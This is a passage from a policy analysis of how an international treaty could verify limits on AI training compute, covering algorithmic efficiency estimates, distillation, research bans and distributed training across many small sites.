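This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were also using more compute every year while their methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Anson Ho, who led the study, later conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false and could bias the result a good deal.

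Predicting text well is also some distance from what governments worry about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To learn how much compute alone contributes, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family, Meta used the same methods at several sizes. On average, multiplying the compute by 2.7 raised the score by about 0.17. Better methods raised the scores of leading models by about 0.30 a year beyond what their extra compute explained. A year of better methods was therefore worth about 1.8 of those steps, and

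2.7^1.8 ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which model family is used. It is about 5 times a year for the first Llama family, about 4 for the second, and 20 for the third. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, measured something slightly different in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), namely how quickly other developers can match a capability once someone has reached it. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that uses weights Scher chose.

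Several of those lines run through only two or three models, and one of them falls 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Scher estimates an overall rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

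Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high figures more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 40 in a year. But the newer model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and the extra compute this takes offsets some of the saving in training.

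Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three figures, all between 3 and 4. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one covers pre-training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of using models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a price-based estimate. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for models that anyone can download. In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

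### What the estimates imply for a threshold

The table applies these rates to Grok 4. The last column shows when a developer could train an equally capable model in six months with fewer than 10,000 H100s, roughly the number in the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. At 40 percent of peak speed, a six-month run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 79,000 H100s. The 2.1 in the first row comes from a study of how efficiency gains depend on the size of training runs.

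| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Years until the run falls to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until it needs fewer than 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 1.0 | 0.5 |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At a rate of six, a 10,000-chip site would have been able to match its capability by September 2026, and at a rate of three, by around the middle of 2027.

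The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, that it improves equally for large and small runs, and that the developer who wants to cheat has access to the best methods. It counts only the final training run, not failed attempts or experiments. It also assumes the chips stay the same, although newer chips could let a site with the same electrical power finish the run sooner.

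Grok 4 may be too high a starting point, because xAI used so much compute to train it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A six-month training run of GPT-5's size would need about 16,000 H100s. Even if the compute needed to match that performance fell only threefold a year, the number would drop below 10,000 in about five months.

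### Whether the gains would continue under a ceiling

All of these rates come from a period when training runs kept getting bigger. If an agreement stopped that growth, methods might also improve more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods.

Most of the newer methods cut the compute needed by a fixed and modest factor, less than ten in total. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs, an early transformer's advantage is about 350 times.

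Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the improvement came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer limited to tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period.

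This is encouraging for supporters of a compute ceiling. If most of the gains appear only as runs grow, a ceiling would slow those gains, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. It would also make new methods harder to discover, because a method that works well in a huge run may show little benefit in a small one.

But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the results to runs thousands of times larger. The study also does not cover developments after 2023. Epoch AI observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains depend on larger runs.

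Better data could explain it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared small models that paired older or newer designs with older or newer collections of text. The makers of the newer collections use a trained program to pick the most helpful text from the whole internet. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. If so, a ceiling might slow progress less than Gundlach and colleagues expect, because a developer can keep improving the text without making the run larger.

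In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the scores of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better methods contributed about 0.30 of that. This suggests that if compute were held constant, progress would continue at a little over half its recent speed. At that rate, another advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years instead of two. The study assumes that better methods help equally at every size, so the projected rate is probably too high if Gundlach and colleagues are right. The rate is also very uncertain, because better methods may have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

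### Training after pre-training

A threshold for pre-training compute can miss much of what makes a recent model capable. Developers follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Models trained this way to reason step by step did as well on some science and mathematics tests as older ones with about ten times the pre-training compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's review. For most of the models Scher examined, reinforcement learning probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training.

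GPT-5 is the clearest example of training compute failing to track capability. Epoch AI found that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet on the combined scale of the Rosetta Stone study, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress. Grok 4 scores 2.51. An inspector who ranked the three models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-5 last, although it is the most capable on this scale.

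An agreement can partly address this by counting all training, as MIRI's draft does through its separate limit on further training of existing models. The mismatch may also shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that progress may slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as developers have available. Total training compute would then become a better guide to capability again.

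### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve a model's results without further training by using more compute on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Scher's index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it answered directly.

A model can also try many times. Suppose it finds a way to break into a certain program in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts succeed independently and the attacker can test each one, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Training compute is the same whether the model gets one attempt or 22, so a training threshold applies equally to both cases.

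How much this matters depends on the cost. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working software attacks for about $24 each, and argues that such costs hardly restrict a criminal group or a state. A critic replied that the cost of inference still matters for the most difficult tasks AI can now do. Both may be right, since the tasks a model can only just do also need the most attempts.

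### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which are often better training material than ordinary text. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled Grok 4 would need 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although one small, old model is weak evidence about what works at the frontier.

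Distillation appears to save so much compute because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. An agreement could count both, but inspectors would have to know where the training text came from. The Rosetta Stone study tried to exclude distilled models and found that for many models, public information does not show whether the developer used distillation.

Distillation is a serious problem for an agreement meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading. Companies can refuse access to their models, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Distillation is less of a problem for an agreement meant to prevent models more capable than any that exist, because a small model that imitates a larger one does not usually surpass it. Under MIRI's draft, developers below the compute limit could use today's models as teachers to catch up,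 but would need other methods to surpass them.

### Lowering the threshold every year

Negotiators could schedule cuts to the threshold as efficiency improves, but the limit would become too loose if they underestimated the rate of improvement. If they expected a threefold gain each year, they could divide the limit by three every January. But if the actual gain were sixfold, after three years the limit would be 27 times lower while the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 216-fold. Developers could then comply with the limit while training models with capabilities that once required eight times the original limit.

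Even a correct schedule would eventually make violations too small to find. In six months, 10,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ would reach that level in two and a half years if it fell by a factor of three a year, or in a year and a half if it fell by a factor of six. After that, satellites could no longer reliably find a site large enough to break the rule, and inspectors would depend mainly on records of who owns the chips.

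Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement would also cost more, because more organisations would be able to break the rules. If the limit fell far enough, a violation would require only less advanced chips, which a state might be able to make in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to become a problem before hidden factories do.

Each reduction in the compute limit would also outlaw some work that was legal the year before. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto a reduction that hurt its companies. The treaty could prevent this by making reductions automatic unless both governments agreed to suspend them. Basing the reductions on the live benchmarks that Gupta and Reddie favor would replace a guess about efficiency with a measurement, but no one could take that measurement until the model had been trained.

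### Restricting research on efficiency

MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research is meant to stop efficiency from improving. It would cover research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, but not narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce it, partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

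Inspectors would also have one technical check, since an unapproved method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research. This check would work well against a company that wanted to use its discovery openly, but a state could keep the discovery secret until it was ready to leave the agreement, then train a much better model than its rivals expected.

Small experiments would be very hard to detect. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on research problems, gives each a budget of 40 chip-hours. Eight H100s would use that up in five hours, performing around 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Gundlach and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because small experiments may fail to reveal the methods that matter most in large runs. Work on data is less reassuring, because companies also sort and clean text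 for ordinary reasons.

The same benchmark weakens the argument that governments only need to watch a few thousand people. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, *TasteVal* estimates that the human experts would have needed 2.3 times as much compute to match its results. For GPT-4 the figure was 0.03, meaning the experts would have needed only 3% as much compute as the model. The range for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and finding a better solution to a set problem is only part of research. But if AI systems can do a good share of the work, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it. Efficiency could also improve faster than it did in the years the current estimates cover.

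A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because neither government could be confident that the other had no secret team of fifty people. It would probably still slow progress, since most researchers publish their work or want to use it, and a ban would make both risky.

### Limiting capacity instead of training

An agreement could limit how much computing power anyone may use at once, whether for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access already limits Chinese companies in roughly this way.

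Capping inference is difficult because popular services need many chips for harmless work. A company that answers homework questions for a hundred million people may use far more inference than a project to design weapons. A cap low enough to restrict the weapons project would shut down the service, unless inspectors could tell what the chips were producing. Determining that is harder than telling training from inference, and it would expose users' conversations.

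A compute cap would do little against a single attack that costs $24, but it would be more useful against dangers that require many copies of a model to work in parallel. Automating AI research is one example, because a developer with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies.

### The most capable models and the largest runs

Supporters of compute limits can point out that frontier capability still comes largely from scale, despite the case of GPT-5. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the training compute of the top-scoring models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold, while progress in methods shared across the industry was equivalent to only about a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or 11-fold in mathematics. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and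 more data.

Suppose the leading developers keep increasing their compute fivefold every year. A rival that starts with the same compute and equally good methods, but does not scale up, will have one twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute after two years. Its models may be better than last year's best, but they will probably not be the best available. Governments can therefore learn a lot about who is at the frontier from the size of training runs, even if they have to raise the reporting threshold from time to time to avoid receiving too many reports.

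This is a good argument for an agreement to declare large runs, but not for a permanent ban above a fixed number. Such a ban is meant to keep everyone away from a certain capability, so it has to be judged by the least compute that reaches it. A ban would also remove the pattern that the argument relies on. If every developer stopped just below the same ceiling, differences in method would decide who was ahead, and the size of their runs would no longer show it. *Secret Sauce* found that these differences can be very large in mathematics, where models near the top of the efficiency range got 186 times as much out of each unit of compute as those near the bottom. Some developers had probably concentrated on mathematics, so the gap in general ability may be smaller.

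### Retraining old models at several sizes

One forecast provides a quick check on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored about 66 on Scher's index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic who questioned his method predicted 3 × 10²³, a nearly thirteenfold reduction. If the lowest compute used to reach 65 is instead near 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would fit a threefold yearly reduction. The index changes over time, so anyone who checks the forecast has to give the new models the same tests.

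That check would not show whether the gains would continue under a compute ceiling. To find out, governments could pay for a larger version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would take the best training methods of 2023, 2025 and 2026 and use each year's methods to train four models, with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s could do all twelve runs in about ten days. The researchers would then compare the models on questions that no developer had seen.

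If 2026 methods needed a tenth of the compute that 2023 methods did in training runs of every size, a compute ceiling would not slow the gains, and the threshold would have to fall at the full rate. If they needed a third of the compute in the smallest runs and a thirtieth in the largest, a ceiling would hold back much of the progress. Repeating the runs with old methods and new text, then with new methods and old text, would show how much of the gain came from data. The researchers could also give every finished model the same reinforcement learning and amount of inference, to see whether these help small models as much as large ones. The main obstacle is that the best methods are trade secrets, so the leading developers would have to take part or let the researchers work inside their companies.

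## Whether training can be spread across many small sites

A compute limit applies to a whole training run, but inspectors look for sites. If a developer could divide a run among a hundred small data centers, satellites might miss all of them, and each might look too small to matter. Developers have mostly avoided training one model at several separate sites, called distributed training, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but newer methods require far less data exchange.

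### Why developers train in one place

In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the text. To keep the copies identical, the groups average their changes after every step, which can happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, one set of changes takes up

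70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

A connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to send 140 gigabytes. If that exchange happened at every step, communication alone would take three and a half years in a run of 100,000 steps. Links inside a data center are much faster. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put them at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, so the same exchange takes seconds.

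The chips also have to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. An engineer can replace a broken chip in the same building fairly quickly, but a site across a slow or unreliable connection is harder to manage.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that sites can exchange their changes far less often. Their method works as follows:

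1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, for 500 steps in the main experiment.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements.
5. A second program, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the copy from which they all started. It also continues part of the movement from earlier rounds, which works better than averaging alone.
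6. Every site receives the new shared copy and begins the next round.

For example, suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.06. Plain averaging would set it to 1.08. If the parameter also rose in the previous round, the outer optimizer might move it a little further, perhaps to 1.10.

Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the number of exchanges for the 70-billion-parameter model from 100,000 to 200, and the communication time from three and a half years to 2.6 days. A common averaging method moves about twice as much data over each link, which would double both times.

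Douillard and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and an exchange at every step. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9 percent worse.

The largest model in these experiments had just 400 million parameters, and adding sites soon made little difference. Going from eight sites to 64 multiplied total compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

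### Smaller updates and looser timing

Later methods also reduce the size of each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. With changes rounded to four bits, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

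SparseLoCo, a method from the company Covenant AI and its collaborators, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and saves the rest for later rounds. This shrinks an update for a 72-billion-parameter model from 144 gigabytes to about 2, which the 1-gigabit connection could send in about 16 seconds.

These savings weaken Scher and Thiergart's proposal to slow the connections between groups of chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters, exchanging changes once every 500 steps would cut communication time from five years to less than four days, even without compression. Inspectors would have to set a much lower limit and keep checking that it left enough capacity for permitted inference but not training.

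Google has also removed the need for sites to keep pace with one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program combines the changes from whichever sites are ready, and the others catch up later. In the paper's simulation of 2.4 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 13 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 40 percent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, compared with 86 percent for training split into 16 independent groups. Google developed the method to cope with hardware failures, but it could also let a run continue after inspectors shut down one site.

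A different approach splits the model itself among the participants, so that each holds only some of its layers. Epoch AI notes that this becomes easier as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between participants but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Verifiers therefore can't assume that very large models will always need one large site.

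### How much compute is lost

Distributed training usually needs more compute to produce an equally good model. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo on models of different sizes, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplied the requirement by 1.5 again, the figures would be:

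| Number of sites | Compute needed, compared with one site |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 512 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Only the first row is based on measurements, and Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation to 10,000 sites naive. Douillard and colleagues' results with 64 sites suggest that the loss could be larger, although their 150-million-parameter model may have had little left to gain from more compute.

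A limit in FLOP is slightly stricter for a distributed run, because the developer reaches the limit with a weaker model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 64 sites would produce a model about as good as one trained with 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. This safety margin is modest, because if training methods become three times as efficient each year, they make up for the loss in about nine months.

### Volunteer runs over the internet

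*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 study of what these methods mean for governance, distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that train models over the internet. A verifier also has to consider a state that secretly trains models across many small sites.

Community projects have published the most about their results. The table compares three of them with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The FLOP figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of text).

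| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Reported loss | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 18 percent of the time spent on exchanges | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 percent of the time spent on exchanges | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 37 percent less efficient than an H100 cluster | 19,000 times as much |

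The losses are not directly comparable. The first two include only the time chips spent waiting, not any extra compute needed because the sites exchanged changes less often.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s. Its next model, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 computers for reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute. Most of these computers only had to download the current model, attempt tasks and send back the results. Together they did four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model, so an agreement that counted only the computing used for updates would miss most of the total. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in the ordinary way, at one site.

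*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with the right hardware could join and earn cryptocurrency. About 17 participants contributed at any one time. They trained separately for 20 minutes, exchanged compressed changes to the model for about 70 seconds, and repeated this until they had trained the model on 1.1 trillion fragments of text.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had different training data, so the comparison cannot show how much distributing the training hurt performance. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's Consilience 40B, an earlier model of similar size, as the largest distributed run up to that time. It scored 24.2 percent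 on MMLU when Lidin and colleagues tested it, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, data center chips more than twice as fast as an H100. Each therefore had more than 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI's draft treaty would require to be in a declared facility.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their machines. Avraham and colleagues trained it for 40 days on 330 computers, most with consumer graphics chips. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed about 170,000 fragments of text a second, roughly the work 22 H100s would do at 40 percent of peak speed. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

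Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because organisers would need to attract an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute, but 20 times MIRI's ceiling.

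Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B, so recent growth may have been much slower than twentyfold. But a larger run may have followed. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported plans to begin training, in May, a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, and the reported plans don't show that the run took place.

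Inspectors should be able to find projects like these easily, because the organisers publish their code and recruit participants openly. Stopping one might be harder. Covenant AI's founder left in April 2026, and according to BlockEden.xyz, participants restarted the network from the public code without a central operator. An agreement that only made companies responsible for their training runs would not have covered those participants.

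### A developer that links its own data centers

A large developer can avoid most of the internet's limits by laying its own optical fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect large AI data centers in different regions so that it can train models across them. The main reason is electricity, since a utility may be able to supply several medium-sized sites more easily than one enormous site.

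Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread training across sites with a total of 10 gigawatts, ten times the power of today's largest AI data center. Its hypothetical network has 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites could train a model with 72 trillion parameters and still exchange full updates at every step, so they would not need DiLoCo.

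Each step would take about five seconds of computation, and the exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. The connection would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The sites could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days.

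Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites where they can get enough power, because a long network needs more permits and engineering and can fail in more ways.

Satellites could find all 23 sites, since even the smallest would draw 30 times the 10 megawatts at which detection becomes reliable. Adding up their computation would be harder. If three sites each contributed 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to one model, the total would exceed Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷, but a limit applied to each site separately would allow it. MIRI's ceiling applies to the whole training run, and the American rule on remote access counts linked data centers together.

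To enforce such a total, inspectors have to know which sites are working on the same model. Shavit's method of repeating part of a run should help. If a site claimed to be training alone, inspectors could repeat a segment using only that site's data. The result would not match the original if the model had received updates from other sites. The developer would then have to declare those sites and provide their records. This works only at sites that inspectors already monitor, but a company with 23 huge data centers could hardly keep them secret.

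### A state with many small sites

Secret sites are a harder problem, and there are no known examples. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, a state that wanted to cheat would probably spread them across multiple sites. In their example, each site has 5,000 chips. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

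An agreement therefore can't safely exempt data centers just because they are small. Ten sites of that size would together have 50,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, though they would need about three months to match a model trained with that much compute at one site. Inspectors who judged each site separately would conclude that none could complete such a run in less than a year and a half.

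Spreading training across many sites also creates risks for the cheating state. If inspectors had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten and a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of a hundred. Smaller sites are harder to find, so the inspectors' real advantage would be smaller, but more sites also mean more staff who might talk. One discovery could expose the whole run, because the site's chips would hold a model that it could not have trained alone.

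Still, the main defense is to track chips instead of buildings. In six months, 10,000 missing H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether they were in one building or 64. Spreading them across 64 sites would make them much harder to see from above, but the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site.

Consumer chips leave a gap in this defense. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, and tracking every gaming computer in the world would be impractical. Such chips together trained Pluralis-8B, a small model, but it took many of them to do the work of a few data center servers. Consumer chips probably matter little at present for limits of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. They matter more for MIRI's ceiling, because a network 15 times as large as the one that trained Pluralis-8B could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months if it were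 equally efficient.

### The limit of 16 H100s

MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the parameters, the proposed changes to them and a history of earlier changes. Sixteen H100s could therefore train a model with at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the chips also have to store intermediate results.

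Time is the tighter restriction. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 156 million seconds, or about five years.

H100s can work twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which would cut this to two and a half years. Even then, someone would have to run the machines continuously for years to train one model at the ceiling.

But this applies to one group working alone. Ten groups working together would need about six months at the slower speed, plus some extra time because distributed training is less efficient. The 16-chip limit therefore can't enforce the ceiling by itself. Inspectors would also need records showing how many chips were in small groups, and evidence that those groups were not working together.

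One critic of the draft thought the limit of 16 H100s was too low. At half of peak speed, that many would take nearly 2,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and models of that size have not caused a catastrophe. The critic proposed a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need roughly 50 years to match today's frontier models even if training methods became ten times as efficient.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of ceiling. The critic wanted to prevent anyone from matching Grok 4, while MIRI's ceiling is 500 times lower. With 64 H100s, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 months, or half that time with 8-bit numbers. The critic's allowance for better methods also looks too small. At a threefold improvement each year, methods would become ten times as efficient in about two years, not 50, unless a research ban slowed progress.

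The critic has a stronger point about the burden on ordinary users. The limit that Scher and colleagues chose would affect few individuals now, but more of them as chips improve. A standard server with eight B200s already exceeds it, so a university department or small company that bought one would have to keep it in a monitored facility, even if it only wanted to analyse medical images. A limit of 64 H100-equivalents would allow three such servers. Raising the limit would be reasonable under an agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 64 H100s would need more than a century to reach that ceiling.

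### Measuring the loss at one data center

Researchers could use a single data center to measure how much efficiency training loses when it is spread across many sites. They could divide 10,000 H100s into 1, 8, 64 or 512 groups and slow the connections between the groups to internet speeds. They would train models with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP in each arrangement, using the same text and the best available method for exchanging model updates. The twelve runs would take about 31 hours of computing at 40 percent of peak speed, plus the time spent on exchanges.

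The single-group runs would show how much compute an undivided cluster needs to reach each level of performance. If the 64-group runs needed only two or three times as much, inspectors would have to treat scattered chips almost as seriously as a large cluster, and an agreement would depend on nearly complete chip records. If they needed 20 times as much, and the gap grew with the size of the run, inspectors could tolerate more missing chips and concentrate on larger sites. The researchers should repeat the test with reinforcement learning, where splitting the chips into groups probably wastes less compute.

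Inspectors could use the same equipment to practice recognising linked runs. The host would train some models within one group and others across several groups, then give the inspectors each group's records separately. If the inspectors could reliably tell which groups had worked together, the parties to an agreement could enforce a limit on total compute across declared sites.
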